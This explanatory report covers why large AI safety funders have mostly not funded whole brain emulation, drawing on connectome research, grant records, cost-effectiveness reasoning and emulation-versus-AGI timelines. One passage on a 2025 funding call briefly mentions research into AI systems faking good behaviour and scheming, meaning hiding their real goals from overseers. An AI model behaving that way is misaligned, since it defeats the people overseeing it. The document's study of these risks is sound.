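# Why AI safety funders have mostly declined to fund brain emulation

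## Brain emulation and how safety funders choose grants

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing in software how a particular brain works, closely enough that the program behaves as that brain would. An emulated mouse would run a maze the way the original mouse ran it, and an emulated person would remember, reason and decide as the original person does. Nobody has yet built a whole brain emulation of any animal.

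Some people who worry about AI want to build brain emulations, or at least map the wiring of brains, because they think this is a safer route to powerful software than the machine learning behind today's AI. The large philanthropies that fund AI safety have put little money into the idea. They rarely publish refusals, so their reasons have to be inferred from a few public statements and from essays that staff wrote in a personal capacity.

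### What counts as an emulation

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match outward behaviour, from an emulation, which has to recreate the internal architecture that produces the behaviour. A chatbot trained on a woman's letters might write very much as she does, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it would resemble her brain.

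The field has no official standard for how close the copy must be. Schons's working definition is biological and requires a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, several kinds of cell, connections that grow and wither, chemical signalling, and a virtual body. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead requires a program that behaves truly as a human even over long timescales. The second test matters more for AI safety because a model could get much of the biology right and still stop behaving like the original person within a week, and nobody could then trust it with the work they wanted that person to do.

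Partial emulations and brain-like AI are easy to confuse with full brain emulations. A partial emulation reproduces some of a brain's abilities but not the whole brain or person. Brain-like AI, called neuromorphic AI in older texts, is built on principles learned from the brain without copying any one brain. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience nonprofit in Seattle, lists more accurate and energy-efficient AI of this kind among the possible benefits of emulation research. In the forum essay, much the same prospect is a danger, because partial emulations have to come before full ones and AI developers could use them.

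### Scanning and functionalization

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 memo, divides brain emulation into scanning and functionalization. Scanning means recording which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through what kind of junction, and how strongly. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change.

Artificial neural networks have the same two parts. A trained network is stored as a long file of weights, numbers that each set how strongly one unit influences another. To run it, an engineer also needs the rules for how a unit combines its inputs and what it passes on. Scanning recovers the brain's counterpart of the weights, and functionalization recovers the rules. But engineers normally train a network first and then run it with the weights fixed, while a brain keeps rewiring itself as it works, so its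 rules must also cover learning.

To scan a dead brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically and then image it at a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, fine enough to make out single synapses, the junctions between neurons. In electron microscopy, they cut the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick and image those with electrons. In expansion microscopy, they swell the tissue 16 to 24 times in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. Expansion microscopy also lets them use fluorescent antibodies to show which receptor proteins sit at a synapse, whereas different receptors look alike under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and human proofreaders correct its errors.

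A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At the memo's allowance of 100 bits per synapse, describing all the synapses would take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about two petabytes. That data would have to be extracted from raw images totaling around 10²¹ bytes, some half a million times as much.

This work produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and connections in a nervous system. Making such maps is called connectomics. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the connectome as a matrix in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The matrix omits much, including each synapse's delay and exact strength, and the electrical properties of the neurons. A connectome therefore holds less information than a file of neural network weights, because the strengths of its connections have to be guessed.

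Functionalization gets harder as the timescale lengthens. Physiologists have known for decades the equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. Synapses also strengthen or weaken over seconds, change more lastingly over minutes to hours, and form or disappear over days to weeks, and researchers understand each of these processes less well than the one before. This is partly because imaging at the resolution of single synapses destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses in an intact brain change over a day. Most existing brain models keep their connections fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories, and the memo's author expects such a model to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

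Mineault recounts that in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tested how much of a fly brain's function they could reproduce from wiring alone, using about the simplest model possible. They gave every neuron in a fruit fly connectome the same threshold, time constant and delay. They set the strength of each connection to its synapse count multiplied by a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. The model still reproduced known feeding and grooming circuits. The result is encouraging for flies but may be weak evidence about mammals, because fly brains vary little between individuals and their wiring drives what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the function of a mammal's cortex.

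As of late 2026, the largest brain mapped completely is a fruit fly's. The FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in October 2024. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years. Simple simulations run on these maps. One that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 walks and grooms in a simulated body but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Hobbyists have since connected the male connectome to video games, mostly in ways that make little use of the wiring, and Mineault concluded in September that "we have not uploaded flies". No one has convincingly emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has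 some 300 neurons and a wiring diagram dating from 1986. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and has not been completely mapped. Researchers have modelled only pieces of it, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and no one is close to emulating one.

### Why anyone worried about AI would want one

An emulated person would start out with human values, which AI developers have to train into their systems without any reliable way to check the result. Operators could also, in principle, copy someone they trusted or run the copy faster than real time to get more careful human thought in a crisis. The Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* adds that faster work on emulation might produce "aligned software intelligence" before AGI (AI that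 can do nearly all the cognitive work people do) arrives with goals nobody intended.

### Who the funders are

Foresight is a small funder. Four larger ones matter more here.

- **Coefficient Giving**, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
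- **The Long-Term Future Fund** takes applications from individuals and small groups and concentrates on risk from AI.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** recommends grants that come mainly from the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- **Longview Philanthropy** advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds of its own.

Safety funding is concentrated, so a rejection from Good Ventures greatly affects a small field. The rejection may also have little to do with merit. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures sometimes passes over opportunities that its advisers rate as outstanding, and invites other donors to correct "our blind spots". Coefficient Giving also acknowledges that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research.

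### How a funder compares one grant with another

A safety funder first considers the size of the problem, in this case existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. It then considers how much others already spend, because the first million dollars in a field usually does more than the thousandth. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety as a whole is underfunded by this standard. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, which it estimates is about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Advocates of emulation make the same argument for their own field. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a survey that Schons led, notes that all the people in the world who work specifically on emulation would fit in one workshop room.

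A neglected field may offer good value for money, but it may also be neglected because the work is unlikely to succeed, so the funder also has to judge the chance of success. The funder then considers the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a government agency would have bought the same microscope next year, a philanthropist who buys it today only makes it available a year sooner.

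A single unit, basis points per billion (bp/bn), can combine all of this. It is the number of basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of existential risk that a grant removes per billion dollars spent. A made-up example is a $20 million grant to a laboratory developing a test for deception in AI systems.

1. If the test works, existential risk falls from 10% to 9.8%, a drop of 20 basis points.
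2. The test has a 10% chance of working, so the expected drop is 2 basis points.
3. There is a 75% chance that someone else would have paid for the same work. Only a quarter of the benefit belongs to the grant, which leaves 0.5 basis points.
4. The grant costs 0.02 billion dollars, and 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 bp/bn.

Equivalently, the funder pays $40 million per basis point. The third step, estimating the chance that someone else would have paid, can change the answer as much as the science does. If that chance rises from 75% to 95%, the same grant to the same laboratory drops from 25 to 5 bp/bn.

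Whether 25 is good depends on the funding bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The bar depends on what else the money could buy. NunoSempere (2026) gives an example in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*: a pair of headphones might be worth $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once mentioned an estimate that saving the world is worth $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. That figure can help a donor choose between existential risk and global health, but it doesn't help them choose among safety grants if the next available grant offers a basis point for $100 million.

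NunoSempere gathered or derived several candidate prices. He wrote the piece some years before publishing it, so the amounts are dated, but their range is still informative. The last column converts the amounts.

| Basis for the price | Dollars per basis point | bp/bn |
|---|---|---|
| Spending all the money then available for existential risk to bring the risk to zero | $5.4 million (range $1.5–13 million) | about 185 (range 76–670) |
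| Average record of AI safety researchers | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.8 to 560 |
| One forum user's gut feeling about the grants on offer in 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| The most that a worldwide emergency effort could sensibly cost | $3 billion (range $0.4–23 billion) | about 0.3 (range 0.04–2.5) |

He treats the first row as a price funders should eagerly accept and the last as the most they should pay. The two differ by nearly three orders of magnitude. The second row is the practical alternative to an emulation project, because a funder who doubts the project can always pay for a few more safety researchers.

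Few funders publish these calculations. NunoSempere finds that grant evaluators more often rely on expert intuition with an implicit bar, and estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund spends around an hour on a typical grant. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is unusual in giving numbers. It treats a grant at 1.5 bp/bn as possibly above the author's bar and one at 0.05 bp/bn as considerably below it.

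## What the funders have paid for, declined and said

The largest AI safety funder has paid for brain mapping twice, but not for the sake of AI safety. In March 2016 Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, recommended a gift of $2.97 million to Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 2018 it recommended another $3 million. Both gifts came from its scientific research programme, which also pays for work such as developing a syphilis vaccine.

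### The gifts to Boyden's laboratory

Boyden helped invent optogenetics, a way of controlling neurons with light, and expansion microscopy, which his group published in 2015. Open Philanthropy investigated his laboratory because of a referral from Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei, who had a background in neuroscience, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. He began looking into the laboratory early in 2015 and considered Boyden the most impressive research leader he had dealt with.

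The main attraction was much cheaper brain maps. In its account of the 2016 gift, Open Philanthropy put the cost of a mouse connectome at about $1 billion with existing methods, although optimists thought improved electron microscopy could do it for around $200 million. Boyden's methods might bring the price down to tens of millions. The stated benefits did not include emulation. Cheaper maps could help researchers compare diseased brains with healthy ones and narrow the range of theories worth testing. Neuroscientists can already record from or disturb a few neurons at a time, which is a good way to test one hypothesis about a circuit but leaves many others possible.

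Open Philanthropy also thought the project would struggle to find money elsewhere. The laboratory had about $5 million a year, but much of it was restricted. Many funders preferred to extend existing discoveries and were wary of paying for new tools, and small grants are hard to combine when each has its own conditions. Open Philanthropy's estimate of the gift's counterfactual effect was an important part of the case for making it. Boyden told Open Philanthropy why other sources had not paid but asked it to keep the details confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check that estimate.

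Boyden had hoped to raise at least $20 million over several years to map the brain of a small mammal, possibly the Etruscan shrew. Chris Somerville, a second scientific adviser, found the technical risks acceptable but wanted the laboratory to deal with them before anyone paid for the full project. Open Philanthropy and Boyden settled on a two-year gift with four goals:

1. Expand brain tissue more than 20 times, up from four times.
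2. Write software that traces neurons through images from light microscopes.
3. Find a way to slice expanded tissue, which resembles a soft jelly, and to get antibodies into the slices so that they mark the synapses.
4. Label each neuron with its own mix of colours or its own DNA barcode, so that researchers can match up the pieces of one cell.

The tracing software and the antibodies mattered most. The laboratory could have made progress with tissue expanded only five times, and it could fall back on the colours if the barcodes failed.

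Open Philanthropy planned to review the work after 18 to 24 months and consider further support if it had gone well. The second gift, which Open Philanthropy describes only briefly, extended the work to brains from various organisms. Laboratories have since reached the 20-fold expansion that was the first gift's goal. Open Philanthropy had also hoped that early progress would make the area look less risky to established funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH did later launch a connectomics programme, with a first round of 11 grants projected to total $150 million over five years, but it is unknown whether the gifts had anything to do with that.

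These gifts are weak evidence that the largest safety funder once thought emulation was a good bet. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had not compared the project with others in neuroscience, or neuroscience with other basic sciences. It had relied heavily on Amodei's recommendation and on Somerville, who had never handled a major project for it. It made the gifts partly to learn how to fund science, and did not intend to choose grants this way in the long term. It also heard an argument that brain mapping might make AI more dangerous, but judged it too speculative to affect the decision.

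### The 2025 call for AI safety research

Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff have had different priorities from its science staff. In early 2025 they invited applications for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, which do not include emulation or connectomics. Most of the areas concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Applicants could propose ways to make these models misbehave, detect when they are faking good behaviour, or predict their actions from their internal activity.

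Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 listed areas, although applications within them had priority. It wrote that it favoured areas its grant evaluators already knew, and that it was not ranking research by importance. An advocate of emulation could have applied under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which was open to entirely new approaches. But this was one of three areas with a high bar, and Open Philanthropy advised applicants to choose another area if they could. Applicants also had to explain how their approach would avoid scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from the people overseeing it.

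Open Philanthropy did not say why it left emulation out, so its reasons can only be inferred. It thought AI systems might automate most knowledge work within a few years, and it wanted research that would help control systems descended from today's language models. Emulation would do little to help with that unless it arrived in time to replace or supervise those systems. This may explain the omission better than the slowness of emulation research does, because Open Philanthropy wanted to fund some fundamental research even though it acknowledged that such work can take decades to become useful. The size of the grants may also have mattered. They would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million, which is enough for a laboratory or a new research team but far less than Boyden had wanted for mapping one small mammal.

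Open Philanthropy also gave applicants a short list of other funding sources, including the Foresight Institute's AI grants programme, which does pay for emulation.

### The other funders' records

The Long-Term Future Fund usually makes grants too small for a brain-mapping project. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported payments of $982,469 to 18 grantees in *July 2021*, an average of about $55,000, and about $2.1 million for 34 grantees in *December 2021*, or a little over $60,000 each. A grant of that size might cover a literature review, a workshop or part of a researcher's salary.

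The fund's public reports are also incomplete. Bergal and colleagues note that by July 2021 the fund had made public reporting optional for grantees. Two grantees asked to be left out of the next report, and the managers referred two more grants, totaling $110,000, to private funders. A small emulation project could therefore have received money without appearing in the reports. Bergal and colleagues give an overall acceptance rate of 54%, excluding applications that the managers dismissed at first sight, but they don't break it down by subject.

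More money passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which estimates that its 2026 rounds, a main one and three new themed ones, will distribute $20 million to $40 million. The fund says that several recommenders each state how valuable further money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then allocates money for the recommenders in turn, based on those values. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their figures, while the donors decide how far to trust each recommender and can make final changes. The fund therefore has no single grant committee whose opinion of emulation an outsider could look up. An emulation project could miss out because no recommender knew the field, even if nobody had decided that emulation was a bad idea. One enthusiastic recommender might also be enough to get it some money.

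These funders' sources of money also overlap. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an applicant to both may be asking for some of the same money twice.

Longview Philanthropy runs the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), a public fund for catastrophic risks from emerging technology. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025. That is half of what Open Philanthropy gave Boyden in 2018, and the fund has to spread it over every risk it covers. Longview also advises wealthy donors, who need not publish what they give.

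The FTX Future Fund was another large donor for a few months. It launched in February 2022 and published its first grants that June, along with "regrants" chosen by people outside the fund. It ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed. The FlyWire map came out almost two years later, so the fund never considered the field in its present state.

All these organisations publish their grants far more readily than the applications they reject, so "mostly declined" is partly an inference from how little emulation work they have visibly funded. They may also have funded little because few people applied. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Schons, 2025) puts the number of people working on emulation worldwide at fewer than 500. Many of them have university posts or company jobs and may never have asked a safety funder for money.

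### Why a refusal reveals little

Outsiders can't tell from a refusal why Open Philanthropy declined a project, according to Luke Muehlhauser of its AI governance and policy team. He wrote in late 2024 that the organisation turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across, and that most of the guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. Very often, he said, it thought the work was good but considered itself the wrong organisation to fund it, or had other priorities that quarter. Open Philanthropy also recommended projects to more than 20 other donors it advised, who declined most of them.

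A critic replied that refusals used to be more informative. Until late 2023, the critic said, Open Philanthropy's staff had maintained that it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them considered much more cost-effective than average. Muehlhauser answered that the staff had always disagreed about which grants met the standard for funding and had never decided by majority vote. Both accepted that much had changed in the past year, mainly Open Philanthropy's relationship with Good Ventures.

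By mid-2024, Good Ventures had decided to leave a handful of sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones in the near term. Open Philanthropy cited research on whether digital minds could have moral status as one topic that its staff wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures wrote in the discussion that every cause took some of his limited energy as well as money, and that it took more energy when he lacked conviction. He hoped that a wider range of donors would come to share both the expense and the effort.

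An emulated person would be a digital mind, so a donor who avoids digital minds might well avoid emulation too. That is a guess, since neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy made the connection in the announcement. Good Ventures' decision not to enter new causes may have mattered more. Emulation would have been new to it as AI safety work, and Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a higher bar for recommendations that took up Good Ventures' limited time. A good emulation proposal could have failed on those grounds before anyone estimated its benefits.

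Other donors can fund work that Good Ventures will not. In June 2026 Longview was inviting proposals on the possible consciousness, welfare and legal position of AI systems, a subject Good Ventures had ruled out two years earlier. The call is about the treatment of AI systems and does not offer to fund emulations.

### The 2026 memo

The fullest public case that anyone at a large safety funder has made against funding emulation is a personal post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably arrive too late and cost too much to help with the arrival of AGI, and that funding them before then is probably not cost-effective.

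The news aggregator PulseAugur lists the author as "djbinder". This is very probably Damon Binder, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, although the only evidence is the username and how well the subject fits his work. According to his staff profile, he joined Coefficient Giving's biosecurity and pandemic preparedness team in September 2022. He has a doctorate in physics and previously studied existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the standard reference work on emulation some fifteen years ago, also worked. In his profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Binder adds that he thinks about whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies.

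The memo presents Binder's own views, in the first person, and is not Coefficient Giving's policy. Binder works on risks from biology, while other teams handle AI grants. The memo also appeared in 2026, after the call for AI safety research had closed, so it cannot be the reason emulation was missing from the list. Colleagues may have held similar views earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

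The author wrote *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to a note at the top, the ideas are the author's own and the main text was extensively edited, but Claude wrote most of the appendices. Several of the memo's estimates, including the cost of laboratory work and the effect of brain research on the pace of AI, come from those appendices and so need more checking than the main argument. For biology and engineering, the memo relies mainly on Schons's *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey meant to attract people and money to the field. The memo and the survey mostly agree on how hard emulation is but differ on whether it is worth paying for now.

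The memo is also limited to whether emulations could reduce risk while AGI and superintelligence are first being developed, and leaves aside their longer-term uses and moral status. Its verdict depends on the size of the grant, and a $10 million project might meet the author's standard for funding. One commenter called the memo correct and important, and regretted that almost nobody was reading it.

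### Who pays instead

The Foresight Institute is the clearest exception among funders concerned with AI safety, and has publicly said it hopes emulation could arrive before AGI. It first planned to give out $1 million to $1.2 million a year across three neglected areas, one of which was neurotechnology and emulation. The annual total for the whole programme has since grown to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million, according to the institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. Single grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000. Even if every dollar went to emulation, the yearly total would be smaller than the two Boyden gifts combined.

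The projects that Foresight Institute has funded cover most parts of the problem:

- **Scanning.** One researcher proposed to combine expanded tissue with X-ray imaging, which could remove the bottleneck in imaging speed and bring a human connectome within reach. Another project developed a standard procedure for mapping whole brains with light microscopes.
- **Functionalization.** A team received seed money towards measuring how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs.
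- **Partial emulation.** One project aims to build a copy of an animal's behaviour from detailed recordings, with a kind of Turing test to judge whether the copy is good enough.
- **Growing a brain in software.** Another researcher is simulating how a mature brain develops from a single precursor cell, as an alternative to scanning a finished one.
- **Recruitment.** Foresight paid for a comprehensive report on emulation at human scale, evidently the one that Schons led.

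The circle of people involved is very small. Schons recalls in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that he and Isaak Freeman set out in November 2024 to write a good article on emulation and found that nobody had done the groundwork. Both are among Foresight's grantees, Schons under the company Eon Systems and Freeman under Boyden's laboratory. Most of the facts in the sceptical memo came from the resulting report, so Foresight's money helped inform the main case against funding the field.

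For its neurotechnology grants, Foresight Institute prefers pragmatic work, such as partial or "lo-fi" emulation, to "costly long-term research". It has told applicants that it is shifting the focus of these grants and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. Foresight knew about the timing problem from the start. Sandberg asked in the title of a keynote included in its *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) whether the outcome would be "Too Little, Too Late".

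Foresight Institute has not dropped the subject, though. In 2026 it is opening centres in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, computing power and office space. Its *Fund the science and technology of the future* lists seven areas of work for them, one of which combines AI for neuroscience, brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation. Emulation therefore competes for this money with subjects as distant as longevity research and molecular nanotechnology.

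Some philanthropists pay for related neuroscience without stating any interest in AI safety. In May 2024 Princeton University (2024) announced money for a project to map how the brain's network of neurons functions, from a fund that Eric and Wendy Schmidt endowed. The fund supports exploratory work that is often too risky for government grants. Open Philanthropy had seen much the same gap in 2016. Maps of function could also help with functionalization.

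Smaller donors support the Carboncopies Foundation, an American non-profit devoted to emulation. Its *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) asks for donations to buy hardware and software for brain modelling experiments.

Eon Systems is pursuing emulation as a business. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* presents the company's simulated fly as a brain brought back in digital form, and cites a 2024 paper in which a model matched a real fly's neural responses with 91% accuracy. The piece is promotional, and the simulated fly cannot form memories. Eon's stated aim, unlike Foresight's, is for emulation to help people flourish in a world that already has superintelligence. Investors who share that aim could support emulation even if they agreed with the memo that it will come too late to make AGI safer.

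## Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

An emulation that arrives years after AGI cannot make the arrival of AGI safer. This is one of the main arguments in the 2026 memo, which was written in a personal capacity. The large safety funders have not published a view on the timing of emulation, so any claim that timing influenced their decisions is an inference.

The argument has four steps:

1. At the current pace, a human emulation is at least two decades away.
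2. AGI will probably arrive sooner than that.
3. AGI could then speed up work on emulation, but the remaining experiments and scanning would still take roughly a year or longer.
4. By then, AI developers may have built systems far more capable than the first AGI, and the emulation would have missed the period in which it could help.

The first two steps could fail if machine learning stalls or emulation research speeds up greatly. The last step could fail if governments enforced an international moratorium on building more capable AI.

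### Forecasts for emulation and for AGI

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. His error bars add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, so the first human emulation might not come until the 2090s.

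The Allen Institute also estimates that emulating a fly or fish brain will take three to eight years, and a human brain "a few decades". These figures come from the survey that Schons led and one of the institute's investigators co-wrote, so they aren't an independent estimate.

Estimates in this field can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and Schons considered brain emulation absurd. He now thinks the mouse map could take about five years. He credits expansion microscopy, the nonprofit E11 Bio's method for giving each neuron its own colour, and Google's tracing software PATHFINDER, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. A few more advances like these could bring the later dates forward too. But all three speed up scanning, and functionalization is harder to speed up.

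Most forecasts put AGI much earlier than human brain emulation. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). Even the latest of these dates, 2046, is slightly before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AGI took longer than forecast and emulation arrived sooner.

AI's capabilities in December 2026 make a late AGI look less likely. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They still fall short of doing nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and nobody can infer from their achievements when AGI will arrive. But progress would now have to slow sharply for AGI to take more than twenty years.

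AI progress should also help brain research, as it already does with tracing neurons. Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The memo's author accepts that spending on the scale of today's AI investment would make emulation arrive sooner, but thinks nobody will spend that much on it before AGI.

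Schons took up emulation mainly to limit the risks from advanced AI. He hoped AI systems with human thought and behaviour built into them would share human values. He is now less sure of this, given how fast AI is advancing, and emphasises the scientific and medical uses more.

### Why functionalization is the slow part

There is still no emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, mainly because there is too little data on how its neurons behave. The best recordings cover about half of its roughly 300 neurons, in worms that cannot move, for a few minutes. When the worm crawls freely, the share drops below a third, because its head swings too fast for the tracking software. Lack of computing power is not the explanation, since, as Schons points out, a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

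Recording a whole mouse brain is much harder. Researchers can film up to a million mouse neurons at about 20 frames a second. To record all 70 million at 200 frames a second, they would need 700 times as much data, much of it from tissue too deep for light to reach. Schons does not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the near future. Researchers would instead have to infer much of the activity from the structure and chemistry of dead brains, an approach he describes as speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

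Even complete recordings of this kind would mostly show how neurons respond from one moment to the next. An emulation that learns also needs rules for how neurons and synapses change over hours and days. To find these rules, a researcher could grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a known way, wait, and then measure its molecules. The measurement kills the neuron, so each neuron can be measured only once. To compare the changes after an hour with the changes after a day, the researcher needs two neurons and has to assume they started out alike.

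Nobody knows how many such measurements an emulation would need. According to the memo, a few hundred recordings were enough to work out classic learning rules for one type of synapse, but no one has tried to find the full set of rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types. The memo suggests that a million measurements might be enough if each type can be studied separately. If the types affect one another's rules, the number could reach 100 million or more.

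Small errors in an emulation could also have large effects. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and differences in a single gene all change how people feel, remember or think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first and then gradually change, as a person might after months on a drug, and a short test would not detect this.

It is not entirely clear how much of this problem Schons's dates allow for. The memo's author reads them as forecasts for a model with frozen connections. But the definition of an emulation that Schons uses requires connections that change, and he acknowledges that no existing model meets it. He says the first emulations will probably be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A copy of one particular person would come later.

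### What the fly models can and cannot do

Schons's later dates depend on success with a small brain first, so the latest fly models are a useful check on those dates. Most of these models build on the simple model of feeding and grooming in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Experiments confirmed most of that model's predictions, but it had no body, and most of its neurons stayed silent while it ran.

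In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a larger test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 cells from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, keeping the 2024 model's settings unchanged. They first tried 15 pathways that biologists understand, and seven behaved as they do in real flies. Some of the failures had clear causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's neuron, because the map does not record the electrical connection that partly joins the two in a real fly.

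They then gave the network a simulated body and released it among obstacles and odour sources. It reached 95% of the sources, but only 18% when they shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections. This looks like strong evidence that the network's navigation depended on the real wiring.

A second group rebuilt Minnick and colleagues' experiment in *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) and found that the steering came instead from a rule the original researchers had written by hand. The rule slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, so the fly turned towards it. The network supplied one number, which set how attractive the odour was. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed, the fly found an average of 22.9 of the 32 sources with the shuffled network and 23.5 with the real one. The rebuild was not exact,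 since its intact fly reached fewer sources than the original had. But Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that their experiments did not show the connectome computing the turn.

Muñoz Arias also ran tests on both the female and the male maps. With no added controllers, the simulated flies extended their mouthparts towards sugar and their legs resisted a push. The leg circuits produced a walking rhythm too, but only in a simplified model without individual spikes. The flies could not stand up or coordinate six legs, and in free flight they tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. To get them to walk or fly, he had to add engineered controllers that took commands from the simulated brain.

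He suggests several explanations. The number of synapses between two neurons is a poor guide to the strength of their connection, and the maps leave out chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. The simulated body may also be wrong. All but the last of these explanations involve functionalization.

Researchers can hide such gaps by training part of the model. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three co-authors connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body through an artificial neural network. After training, the body walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. A video of a simulated animal moving realistically is therefore almost no evidence that anyone has emulated its brain.

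A better test is to compare activity inside the model with recordings from living animals. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model that researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November. They linked a map of the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles, and used machine learning to fill in some of what the map lacks. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in real flies.

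Researchers have also made some progress on learning. Minnick and colleagues let one class of synapse weaken whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. This is a partial exception to the rule that brain models have fixed connections, but the researchers supplied the punishment signal themselves and used a learning rule that biologists had already worked out for those synapses. In the unmodified network, the flies came to avoid the odour even if it had been absent during the punishment. They learned to associate the odour with the punishment only after the researchers cut the strength of another class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

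The target of emulating a fly brain between 2029 and 2034 still looks possible, because in two years researchers have gone from simulating a brain with no body to simulating a brain and nerve cord that can sense, move and learn one thing. But most of the remaining work is functionalization, which will be harder for a mouse, because learning matters more in mice and biologists know far fewer of their individual neurons.

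### If AGI comes first and helps

If AGI arrived tomorrow, it could take over much of the work. It could trace neurons with almost no human proofreading, design better experiments and write better simulations. The memo estimates how long the physical work would then take:

| Step | Months | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need two to four batches |
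| Tests on mice | 2–4 | Each attempt takes weeks to months, and the first may fail |
| Human scan | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

The steps mostly have to happen in order. Researchers cannot test a mouse emulation before they have rules to run it with, and they should not scan a person until the mouse tests have worked. The three ranges total 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total, which would require some overlap, and more than a year as a realistic one. Its summary gives a more pessimistic "several years", which seems to allow for setbacks.

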